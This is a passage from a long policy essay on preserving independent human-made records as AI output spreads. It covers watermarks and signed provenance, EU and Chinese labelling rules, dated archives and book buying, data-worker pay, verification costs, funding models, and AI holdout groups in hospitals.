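Suppose 35% of the texts in a collection are AI-written, 60% of those have a detectable watermark, and none of the human-written texts do. Removing every watermarked text leaves 14 AI-written texts for every 65 human-written ones, so about 18% of the remaining texts are AI-written.

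### Signed records of a file's origin

Cameras and editing programs can instead attach a signed history to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the type of camera, and signs the record with a secret key.
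3. If someone edits the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that lists the changes and refers to the earlier one.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures against a list of trusted certificates.

If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the last signature, and the signer had a trusted key. A signed original would have shown what the camera recorded before an AI tool gave the epaulet oriole a blackbird's features.

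The signature shows which camera took the picture and when, but not whether the scene was real. Someone could display an AI-generated picture of a flooded street on a sharp monitor and photograph it with a signing camera. The photograph would have a valid signature even though the flood never happened. Some Sony cameras also record depth, which can reveal that the subject was a flat screen.

Cameras that sign their images can have faults. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and later revoked its certificates, after a photographer had used the multiple-exposure mode of a Z6III to make it sign an image taken with another camera.

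More often there is no record to check. Most existing photographs never had one, many websites remove it when people upload a file, and screenshots don't include it. A missing record is therefore as hard to interpret as a missing watermark. A complete record can also endanger photographers by revealing their location and device. The standard lets people leave out these details, but the record is then less useful as evidence.

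Text has no equivalent of a camera that digitally signs each photo as it is taken. A writer can sign an essay, but the signature would be just as valid if a chatbot had written it. Saved drafts and keystroke logs are better evidence that a person wrote the essay, although someone could retype a chatbot's answer.

### Marking rules in the European Union and China

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the marks. These rules took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply, and that grace period has now ended.

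The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code's section on marking. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are equally adequate. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code generally calls for several layers of marking, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

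The exceptions are important for anyone who wants to use the marks to clean training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain which output needs a mark:

| Needs a mark | Needs no mark |
|---|---|
| Summaries of a text | Corrections of grammar and spelling |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | AI translations |
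| Human work mixed with AI-generated material | Transcripts of conversations |
| Images in which AI has added or removed objects in a way that changes the meaning | Source code, and very short texts such as image captions |

An entire web page translated by a model can therefore be unmarked even if every company obeys the law. The European Commission also encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50(2) places the duty on the companies that provide the AI systems. The rule is meant to protect people from deception, and it doesn't require developers to exclude marked content from their training data.

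China's rules took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require both visible labels, which are text, sound or graphics that users can clearly notice, and hidden labels, which are information in the file's data that users can't easily notice. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out the technical details and took effect on the same day.

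Under the Chinese rules, platforms also add their own name or code and a content number to the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. A user who accepts responsibility for labelling the content can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months.

The European and Chinese systems treat privacy differently. The European Commission's guidelines advise companies not to process information about a work's creator when they mark or detect AI content. In China, labelling is partly meant to trace content to its source. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an article by Yu Yonghe, an official at the regulator, who says labelling should show, among other things, "who generated it".

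Compliance with AI-labelling rules is still patchy. In February 2026, China's regulator ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). Two months later, it summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, over ineffective labelling (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Outside China, a March 2026 audit of three AI generators and five social media platforms found multiple gaps (Indicator, *AI labels*). The EU's marking duty did not yet apply then.

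### When a person and a model write together

A single label for a whole text can hide from a developer that its facts and its wording came from different sources. For example, if a fruit grower writes down that frost killed her apricot blossom on April 3 and asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a report, the report can teach a model something new about the weather because she observed the date and the damage herself. But it is a poor sample of how fruit growers write, since the chatbot wrote the sentences.

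Under the EU's guidelines, the report probably needs a mark. A developer who removes all marked text would lose the observation along with the chatbot's prose. A chatbot's argument is harder to detect when someone puts it in their own words, because the text has no watermark and may pass every detector.

Keeping the fruit grower's notes separate from the finished report would solve her case. Where that isn't practical, contributors could add a short provenance record of who made the observations, who wrote the first draft, and whether a tool translated or rewrote it. This is more work than ticking a box for "made with AI", and it depends on contributors' honesty, but it lets a developer keep a text for one purpose and exclude it for another.

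### Dated archives and old books

A chatbot is very unlikely to have written text that existed before ChatGPT's release, so an archive can rely on a text's date instead of having anyone judge the text itself. To let others check the date, the archive stores a copy, calculates its hash, and gives the hash to an independent timestamping service or publishes it where nobody can change it later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed by the date the hash was timestamped or published.

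A page's date has to come from the archive, because the website's owner can easily change the date shown on the page. Even text from before 2022 isn't entirely free of machine output, since the web already contained a lot of machine translation and automatically generated spam. An archive also becomes outdated as the world changes.

Printed books are already a dated archive. A 404 Media investigation published in July 2026, summarised by TMTPost, found that AI companies were buying second-hand books in bulk through ISBNdb, a company that runs a book database. Orders range from 1,000 to a million books. Workers cut off the spines, scan the loose pages and destroy the paper. ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 as free of AI contamination and promises never to name the buyers.

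The buyers seem to have no preference for subject or author and hardly care about price, but nearly all the books they want have an ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition. Publishers began using ISBNs around 1970, so a collection built this way would contain few older printings. One bookseller said weekly sales had risen to several hundred books, five times the usual number.

Anthropic had already done something similar. From early 2024, it spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books, which it scanned and destroyed. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that scanning these books and training on them were fair use, which US copyright law allows without the authors' permission. The judge also found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading about seven million pirated books. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, and another judge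 gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

These purchases create archives that nobody else can use. Many of the books are obscure, such as local histories and works in minority languages, and few copies may survive. Because the buyers are secret and their orders run to as many as a million books, no outsider can check whether a company has destroyed the last copy. A library could reduce this risk by comparing each order with its catalogue before the company cuts up the books, and by keeping its own scan of anything rare.

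### A right of access to human-made data

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, is mainly concerned with private archives. In it, the lawyer Herbert Zech and seven co-authors compare text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers need for sensitive radiation detectors because later steel is slightly radioactive.

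One argument is that newcomers to AI are at a disadvantage. Companies that ran email, messaging, spell-checking or photo storage services before 2022 have large private collections of human data that a newcomer cannot recreate. Established AI companies also have many users whose ratings of answers help improve the next model, while a newcomer needs a good model before it can attract many users. If the newcomers fail, a few companies will control the market and have less reason to improve.

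Existing law does little to help newcomers get data from large companies. Under Article 102 of the EU's treaty rules on competition, a newcomer would have to show that a company is dominant and that its refusal to share data shuts out competitors without justification. The company can invoke copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Such cases take years, and start-ups that depend on investors seldom want a long lawsuit against a large company. Germany introduced a special rule on access to data in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective.

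Zech and the co-authors therefore propose new duties and institutions:

- Holders of large uncontaminated datasets would have to share them with anyone who shows a need, at a price based on reasonable costs.
- Large AI platforms would have to let competitors offer their models there, so that the competitors could collect ratings from users too.
- A data trustee, such as an international organisation, would store the remaining data from before 2022 and add any new data that it can verify as human.

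One proposal for sensitive data is federated learning, in which the holder trains a model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model's parameters. The data stay with the holder, but a model can memorise passages from its training text and later reproduce them.

They also want the trustee to consider data from 2024, because later tools may be able to remove the fairly crude AI text of that time. Pew's figures give this some support, since the detector flagged only about 4% to 5% of .com pages in 2024 crawls, although these crawls also contained many older pages.

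The paper includes serious objections to its own proposal. A huge central store of personal data would threaten privacy, and hackers could steal or contaminate the data. The trustee would also have to remain honest, independent and well funded for decades. Publishing hashes of the stored files would expose later tampering but would not prevent theft.

It is also unclear how much newcomers need this right. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and is open to everyone, so they can already get a great deal of old public text. They cannot get private data, such as emails, but the privacy objection is strongest for that data. Compulsory sharing therefore seems easier to justify for scanned books and for access to users willing to rate answers. Zech and co-authors admit that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models, but argue for acting as a precaution because the damage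 would be hard to undo.

### Wikipedia as a living source

A trustee that wants new human text needs sources that people keep up to date. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate because it stores every version of every article with its date. A developer can take the last version of an article from before ChatGPT's release and see what editors have changed since.

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI text, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that don't exist. Since March 2026, a guideline has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's basic copyedits to their own writing after checking them, and they may use a model to help translate articles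 from other language editions if they know both languages well enough to catch mistakes.

These rules reduce the amount of AI text but do not certify that an article is human-made. Translated articles can contain a model's wording, editions in other languages set their own rules, and volunteers have to find the violations. Creston Brooks and colleagues ran detectors on English articles created in August 2024, before these rules. The detectors flagged more than 5% of them, at a setting that flagged 1% of older articles. Under the guideline, editors need more evidence than style before they sanction anyone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

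### Writers' consent

Wikipedia's contributors agree to a licence that allows anyone to reuse their text under certain conditions. Most other writers have made no such choice about AI training. Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 couldn't have foreseen it, and an author has no say when a company buys and scans a second-hand copy of a book. TMTPost quotes a publishing executive who says AI companies typically offer about $10 per book for a permanent licence, an offer he considers unattractive.

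Fagan (2026), in *Training Data Governance*, describes how AI summaries in search results have sharply reduced visits to the websites they draw on, leading to paywalls, other restrictions and lawsuits. Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured the restrictions in 2024 using C4, a collection of web text. Within about a year, the sites behind 5% of its text had fully barred AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. If such sites are also the ones where people still write most of the text, the open web will lose human writing faster than these percentages suggest.

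A data trustee would face the same problem with old material. It cannot ask permission from millions of forum users, many of whom have died or changed their addresses. It could let people withdraw their texts, but if some groups withdrew more often than others, the archive would represent them less well. Zech and co-authors propose that part of the fees could go to the main contributors to a dataset. Unless the rules define "main contributor", the money might go to the platforms that stored the texts instead of the people who wrote them.

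Consent is easier to get for new work. When contributors submit a text, a website could ask which AI tools they used and whether developers may train on the text. But if developers pay more for human writing, contributors will have a reason to hide their use of AI, so developers would still need to check drafts or original files for a random sample of the texts.

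## What does it cost, and who would pay?

Collecting independent data takes people's time and often delays the result, whereas accepting a model's suggestion takes almost no time or money. The people who put in the time and accept the delay are often not the ones who later benefit from better models.

### Four costs

The most obvious cost is paying people for their work. A developer who orders expert labels pays for them directly. If doctors record blind first readings during their shifts, the hospital pays for their time. iNaturalist's volunteers are unpaid.

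Doing without AI can also leave people worse off, mostly patients or customers. If a clinic switches off its colonoscopy AI one day a week, doctors may be more likely to miss a growth in that day's patients, much as held-out patients go without a useful score. The clinic could instead pay experts to reread stored recordings outside routine care, which would take nothing away from patients but would cost more in expert time.

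Buyers also have to check that the work was done without AI, and workers bear part of this cost. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed AI-written responses, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, only five used an automated detector, and 17 rejected submissions. A quick, fluent worker can lose their pay this way without having used AI.

Finally, developers would have less data, or get it later. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 answers for $10 each and keeps only the 60% that come with convincing drafts. Each usable answer costs about $16.70, and margins of error are about 29% wider than with the full set. The developer bears this loss first, but users share it if the next model is released later or contains less knowledge.

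### What expert data workers earn

AI companies already spend heavily on human judgement. The start-up Mercor recruits professionals to train and test models for clients such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. An earlier Financial Times profile, summarised by Ben's Bites, put the total at about $2 million a day, with pay averaging $95 an hour and reaching $375 an hour for radiologists.

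Judging by these figures, few contractors work full time. Four million dollars a day divided among 30,000 people is about $133 each, or less than an hour and a half of work at $95 an hour.

Advertised pay for experts who help train AI models varies widely. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On December 4, 2026, its median rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

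Workers can earn much less than the advertised rate. In *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* (circe), a pseudonymous engineer at an AI company describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. The friend also did two hours of unpaid onboarding and earned nothing for a problem the model solved quickly. Outlier eventually deactivated his account without giving a specific reason.

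Mercor's contractors have complained of sudden changes too. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that some moved from one project to a nearly identical one for $5 less an hour. Mercor called the claims inaccurate and said it had described the first project as temporary.

Less specialised work pays far worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the median worker's effective pay to about $13.60 an hour. A union helped run the survey and the sample was small, so the percentages may not hold for all American data workers.

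Many data workers cannot easily refuse bad terms. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), three-quarters of respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills. A survey in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) included 15 people who earned less than $50 a month from data work, though some may have worked only a few hours.

Clarkson Law Firm sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025 on behalf of workers. It alleges that both companies misclassified employees as independent contractors and so denied them the minimum wage, overtime and pay for training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the Surge workers' projects served clients including Meta and OpenAI. Scale has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle misclassification claims in California while denying liability, according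 to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

### What the money buys

Much of this work is judging or correcting a model's output. Circe's friend, for example, gave the model a mathematics problem with a single answer. If the model's reasoning went wrong, he marked and corrected the first faulty line, and the model tried again from there. A sound solution typically took up to three or four corrections.

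His corrections were human judgements, but the model had already chosen the approach. They can teach a later model to avoid certain mistakes, but they show little about how a mathematician would have solved the problem without the model. The model also influenced which problems he chose, because he earned nothing for those it found easy. A test made from such problems would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary mathematics.

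Journalists interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describe similar work. One reviewed AI-generated videos for Meta, and another corrected the transcripts and phrasing of xAI's chatbot, Grok. A third wrote rules for a German tool that turns press releases into news articles, work that drew more directly on her knowledge of journalism.

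Other contractors write rubrics, the scoring guides that developers use to train and grade models. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing a bar exam. A lawyer who writes a rubric before seeing any model's answer can supply an independent standard, but a rubric that starts from a chatbot's draft may reward whatever the chatbot tends to include.

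Paying by the task encourages people to start from a chatbot's draft. If a report pays $20 and takes two hours to write unaided but 20 minutes with a chatbot, using the chatbot raises the writer's earnings from $10 an hour to $60. Tight deadlines add to the pressure. In the American survey, more than half of the workers who had a time estimate for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work.

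Buyers can also lose independent judgement by demanding agreement, because experts who are paid only for answers that match the majority learn to guess what the others will say. Pota interviewed expert labellers for *Expertise as Proxy* and found that the process relies on reviewers agreeing on one answer. Requiring agreement suits a physics problem better than a question on which historians disagree.

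### Checking the work without watching the worker

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the buyer then needs evidence of the hours worked. Screen recordings and keystroke logs provide that evidence and help reveal AI use. They also expose workers' private messages and habits, and a platform can use them to push people to work faster.

The need to monitor workers is a serious objection to collecting detailed provenance, but buyers don't need to watch everyone all the time. They could ask for drafts from a random 5% of tasks, or occasionally supervise sessions and compare the results with the person's usual work. A task form could record pasted text without recording anything outside the form. Workers should know the rules beforehand and have a way to appeal, since even good evidence of AI use can mislead.

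Hospital doctors may resist blind first readings if managers can use the results to discipline them. Storing the readings under codes instead of names and giving managers only group results would reduce their fear of discipline, though a regulator might still want to know about a dangerously inaccurate doctor.

### A budget for 10,000 cases

Suppose a group of hospitals wants independent labels for 10,000 scans a year. Two experts read each scan without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. Each reading takes 15 minutes, and the experts' time costs $100 an hour, close to Mercor's average rate. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more.

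The readings take 5,000 hours and cost $500,000. The other rows in the table rest on illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of each scan | 20,000 readings of 15 minutes | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| A third reading where the two disagree | 18% of scans | 450 | $45,000 |
| Supervised repeats to check independence | 5% of the first 20,000 readings | 250 | $25,000 |
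| Recruitment tests and training | 30 experts, 10 paid hours each | 300 | $30,000 |
| Total | | 6,000 | $600,000 |

The experts' rate affects the cost most. At the $375 that some radiologists earn, the first row alone would cost $1.875 million. Hiring through an intermediary would also add to the cost. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to contractors. If the hospitals' intermediary paid out the same share, $600,000 in pay would cost them about $860,000 to $1 million.

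The table leaves out the cost of software and of handling patient data, as well as any benefit patients lose. No patient has to go without AI if the experts read stored scans. But if they make live decisions without AI, and it would have prevented one missed diagnosis in every 200 cases, 50 more patients a year would have a diagnosis missed.

A smaller budget is enough to measure a model's overall accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 randomly chosen scans with reliable labels measure its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, and reading each scan twice costs $50,000 in total. Ten thousand scans reduce the margin to about 0.4 points and are more useful for comparing hospitals or groups of patients.

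A random sample of 10,000 scans is still too small for rare diseases, because it would contain only about ten cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. Finding 100 cases this way would take 100,000 scans and $5 million in readings. A model could pick out likely cases much more cheaply, but as with the tax audits, part of the sample would still have to be random.

Mercor pays its contractors $500,000 about every three hours. A large AI company could easily afford a budget of that size, but a single hospital department might not be able to.

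### Who gains from the records?

Suppose ten developers would each gain $100,000 from the hospitals' labels. Together they would gain $1 million, well above the $600,000 cost, but none would pay for the whole set alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Labels don't wear out with use, so sharing them with an eleventh developer costs almost nothing. The hospitals could charge for access, but the price would exclude some users they could have served at almost no extra cost.

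The problem is worse because the hospitals pay this year, while much of the benefit may come several model generations later, perhaps to companies that don't exist yet.

Making work easy to check also takes effort from the author and saves time for readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures a scientific argument once, whereas every later reader has to reconstruct that structure before checking the argument. If two extra hours from the author save 50 readers ten minutes each, the readers save more than eight hours in total. The author gets none of that time, so journals or funders may have to require the extra work.

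Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof language Lean, is an example of this problem. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes tension between the people who painstakingly check Mathlib's contents and AI start-ups that build on their work, perhaps without giving enough back. Donating AI-written proofs may not help. *EconCSLib* describes its own AI-assisted code as formally correct but probably too bloated and messy to be accepted into libraries that people maintain.

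### Cheap automation and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that records for checking AI will become scarcer relative to AI's output, and more valuable. They compare two costs for each task:

cost of automation = difficulty / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost of verification = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges / expert's experience

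Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of checking the result. More experienced experts can judge a result sooner, but checking still gets more expensive if their wages rise faster than their experience. Companies automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. If checking the output costs a company more than it is worth to them, they have an incentive to use it unchecked and let others bear some of the risk.

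Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts speed up their own replacement. Each correction an expert makes becomes training data, which lowers the cost of automating the next task. An expert who refuses gains little, because another will accept the money. This fits circe's description of data labelling as work that "eats itself". The curse is weaker where the world keeps changing and developers have to keep buying new observations.

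There is good evidence that the cost of automation is falling. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved physics problems for less than $3 each. The formula for the cost of verification is easier to dispute. It includes the expert's wage for the whole time until the truth emerges, because Catalini and colleagues count the period in which someone remains responsible for an undetected error. But a hospital that links scans to death records five years later doesn't pay a radiologist to wait. The delay still has a cost, which better record-keeping can't remove, but the labour cost may be small.

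Another assumption is that checking depends on scarce human time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) agrees that verification "has become the expensive step" in mathematics, because AI can produce papers much faster than people can referee them. But it also presents OSVerify, an AI checker designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the share of correct ones it rejects below a set limit. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) suggests that high verification costs will matter less if they exist only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools.

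Automatic checks can already be very cheap. In *VeriHarness* (2026), which tests AI verification on long tasks, selecting among a model's attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. An expert paid $100 an hour would work less than two and a half minutes for $3.92. However, the checks could miss mistakes that several attempts shared.

Catalini and colleagues predict this weakness. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks. A checker that misses one in ten of those mistakes leaves mistakes in 1% of tasks. If the checker resembles the system and misses half of them, mistakes remain in 5% of tasks. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots greatly increase the number of missed mistakes, but the increase will differ from task to task, and measuring it requires independent labels.

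Such measurement doesn't have to grow as fast as AI's output. A random sample of 10,000 cases measures a system's accuracy about equally well whether the system handles a million cases a year or a billion. This weakens the argument that checking must fall behind. Sampling doesn't help with very rare disasters, because a sample that size has a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a million cases. Nor does it correct individual mistakes outside the sample, to which the warning by Catalini and colleagues still applies.

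They conclude that markets will supply too few shared records of failures and outcomes. Companies keep such records private to gain an advantage, so rivals can't learn from each other's mistakes. Mercor's growth shows that private demand for expert judgement is large, but the strict secrecy agreements its contractors work under also support this conclusion.

### Five ways to pay

Each way of funding independent records gives someone a different reason to pay:

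| Route | Why someone would pay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private contracts | The buyer's own model improves | Results stay secret, and several companies pay for the same work |
| Levies on developers | The law requires it | The money goes to general purposes or old works |
| Conditions in public procurement | Suppliers want government contracts | Suppliers comply on paper, and small firms drop out |
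| Public statistical and scientific programmes | Governments value benefits that many people share | A later government ends the funding |
| Collective licensing | Developers get legal access to many works at once | Payments ignore whether AI helped to make a work |

Private contracts suit tests of a particular product, because its developer gets most of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues would make companies bear more of the cost when their AI causes harm. A developer facing a large insurance bill would then have more reason to pay for independent tests.

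German law already makes manufacturers and importers of copying equipment pay a levy, which collecting societies distribute to authors and other rights holders. In 2023 the legal scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on generative AI providers to support human writers and artists. A levy would produce independent data only if it funded new records with known origins. A 0.1% levy would raise $1 million from every $1 billion of revenue, which would cover the pay in one budget like the one above and most of the pay in a second.

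Governments already attach conditions about data to AI contracts. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. That rule does not require anyone to collect independent records. A public hospital could buy only diagnostic software that saves clinicians' first readings, made before they see the software's output, and gives the hospital a copy. It would also need staff to check that the software does this.

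Public programmes have the strongest record of producing shared ground truth. The Protein Data Bank's American branch receives federal research money, and anyone can use the archive for free. At an often-quoted $100,000 per structure, repeating the experiments behind the 170,000 structures available for AlphaFold 2 would have cost about $17 billion, which no company is likely to have paid for one prediction program.

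Public funding can also end quickly. In February 2025, the US government ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected household data in about 90 countries since the 1980s. A gap in these surveys is permanent, because nobody can go back and interview people about how they lived that year.

Collective licences let creators negotiate through one organisation. In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM introduced a licence that lets AI companies train on participating members' songs in return for royalties. Such a licence pays people for their work, but songs made with AI could earn royalties too. Developers could treat the licensed songs as independent of AI output only if the society also gathered and checked provenance records.

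For records that many developers need, a public programme financed by a levy on the companies that benefit looks like the best combination. The results could stay open. A fixed fund with several years' money in reserve would give the programme some protection against a change of government.

### Exclusive deals and small languages

Private funding can turn independent data into an advantage for the largest companies. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Even a non-exclusive contract can shut out a university or start-up that can't afford the price. An exclusive contract for a hospital's outcome records would do more harm, because outsiders couldn't use the records to check the buyer's claims.

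When public money helps to create the records, the funder could forbid exclusive deals or limit them to a year or two. Sensitive records need a different arrangement, such as a public body that runs developers' models on the data and returns only the models' scores.

Private buyers have little reason to pay for tests in small languages, because a test costs about as much to make for a few speakers as for many. A $50,000 test in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers, costs roughly 70 cents per speaker, while the same test in English costs a tiny fraction of a cent per speaker. Small languages also have fewer experts to recruit, and a community that relies on AI translation may have little recent text written without AI.

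Communities can sometimes collect the data themselves. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, organised a campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The station has since refused to give the recordings to large technology companies, because it wants Māori to decide how others use their language and to share in the benefits. A public fund that insisted on completely open data would exclude such a project. The fund could instead pay for the recordings, let the station control access, and ask it to test outside models on a set of recordings that never leaves its computers.

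## How does this differ from slowing AI deployment?

Slowing AI means releasing systems later, adopting them more gradually or pausing their training. Protecting data means guaranteeing that independent records keep being made, however fast AI is adopted. Those records always cost money, and slowing AI doesn't produce them by itself. A government or a hospital could do either without the other.

A hospital group could introduce a diagnostic system everywhere in a week and still have doctors read a random 1% of scans without it. That would keep unaided human readings in the data without slowing deployment. Another group could take ten years to introduce the system but store only the final diagnoses, without recording which doctors had seen the system's answer. Its doctors would make many diagnoses unaided, but nobody could identify them afterwards.

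### A million cases a year

Suppose a health service handles 1,000,000 cases a year, and the share in which doctors use AI rises steadily from zero to 100% over five years. Half the cases in that period, or 2.5 million, are unassisted. If adoption takes ten years, 5 million are unassisted. In both scenarios, there are no more unassisted cases once adoption is complete. A permanent 1% holdout set, the size that suited a million patients in the earlier illustration, would provide 10,000 unassisted cases every year.

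| Policy | Unassisted cases in the first ten years | Of these, chosen at random | Unassisted cases in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption over five years | 2.5 million | none | none |
| Full adoption over ten years | 5 million | none | none |
| Permanent 1% holdout, with five-year adoption for everyone else | about 2.6 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Slower adoption is a very inefficient way to get independent records. The holdout would take 250 years to withhold AI from as many cases as the extra five years of waiting do. If the AI again prevents one missed diagnosis in every 200 cases, the slower path leads to 12,500 more missed diagnoses in total, while the holdout leads to 50 a year. The records from slow adoption also become dated. Twenty years after the start, the newest unassisted case from the ten-year path is ten years old, because every case since then has used AI.

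The result reverses if the AI does harm. A system that causes one extra missed diagnosis in every 200 cases would harm 12,500 fewer patients if it were adopted more slowly. Gradual adoption therefore makes the most sense when nobody yet knows whether a system helps.

Real adoption can be faster than either path. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% the year before. Part of that increase arises because the 2024 survey asked only about AI built into a hospital's electronic record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still a rise of 29 percentage points in one year, compared with 20 a year in the five-year example. A hospital that uses AI doesn't use it for every patient, so the number of unassisted cases falls more slowly than these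 figures suggest. But the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, so a model may now write the record even when a doctor reaches the diagnosis alone.

### Why late adopters make a poor control group

Places that haven't adopted AI yet differ from those that have in ways that also affect outcomes, so they can't simply be treated as a holdout set. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used answers from 2,174 hospitals to the 2024 survey. They counted a hospital as a delayed adopter if it neither used generative AI nor planned to within a year, or if it didn't know.

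| Type of hospital | Delayed adopters |
|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 25% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 54% |
| Major teaching hospital | 20% |
| Non-teaching hospital | 54% |
| Part of a hospital system | 32% |
| Independent | 69% |
| Urban | 36% |
| Rural | 56% |

Even a huge number of cases doesn't fix this. Suppose that without AI, 20% of patients at large city hospitals would have a complication, compared with 25% at small rural ones, and that only the rural hospitals still work without AI. With 2.5 million rural cases, an analyst can estimate the rural rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, but that estimate would be about 5 points too high for the city hospitals. A random sample of only 10,000 unassisted cases from the city hospitals would give their rate to within about 0.8 points.

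Statistical adjustment can help. Once Everson and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, including the record system and experience with predictive AI, a hospital's size, location and independence no longer made a significant difference to whether it was a delayed adopter, but the company that supplied its record system still did. An analyst could therefore compare hospitals that have the same record system and similar experience. Those hospitals could still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how careful the staff are. Of the hospitals that checked most of their predictive AI for accuracy and bias and also monitored it in use, 40% were already using generative AI and another 40% were planning to. So the hospitals without generative AI in 2024 included some of the most careful ones, as well as small ones with no plans to use it.

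Individual workers also differ in whether they use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about a year after ChatGPT's release. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work. Users were younger and less experienced, but had earned slightly more than their colleagues before ChatGPT existed. The adoption rates are long out of date, but the remaining non-users would still be an unrepresentative sample of unaided work. They would have more experience than average and lower past earnings, and it is hard to guess which way this would bias their records.

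Random assignment solves this only if people cooperate. In August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment with 57 experienced programmers. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. It paid $50 an hour. Many programmers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were leaving out tasks they would hate to do unaided. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

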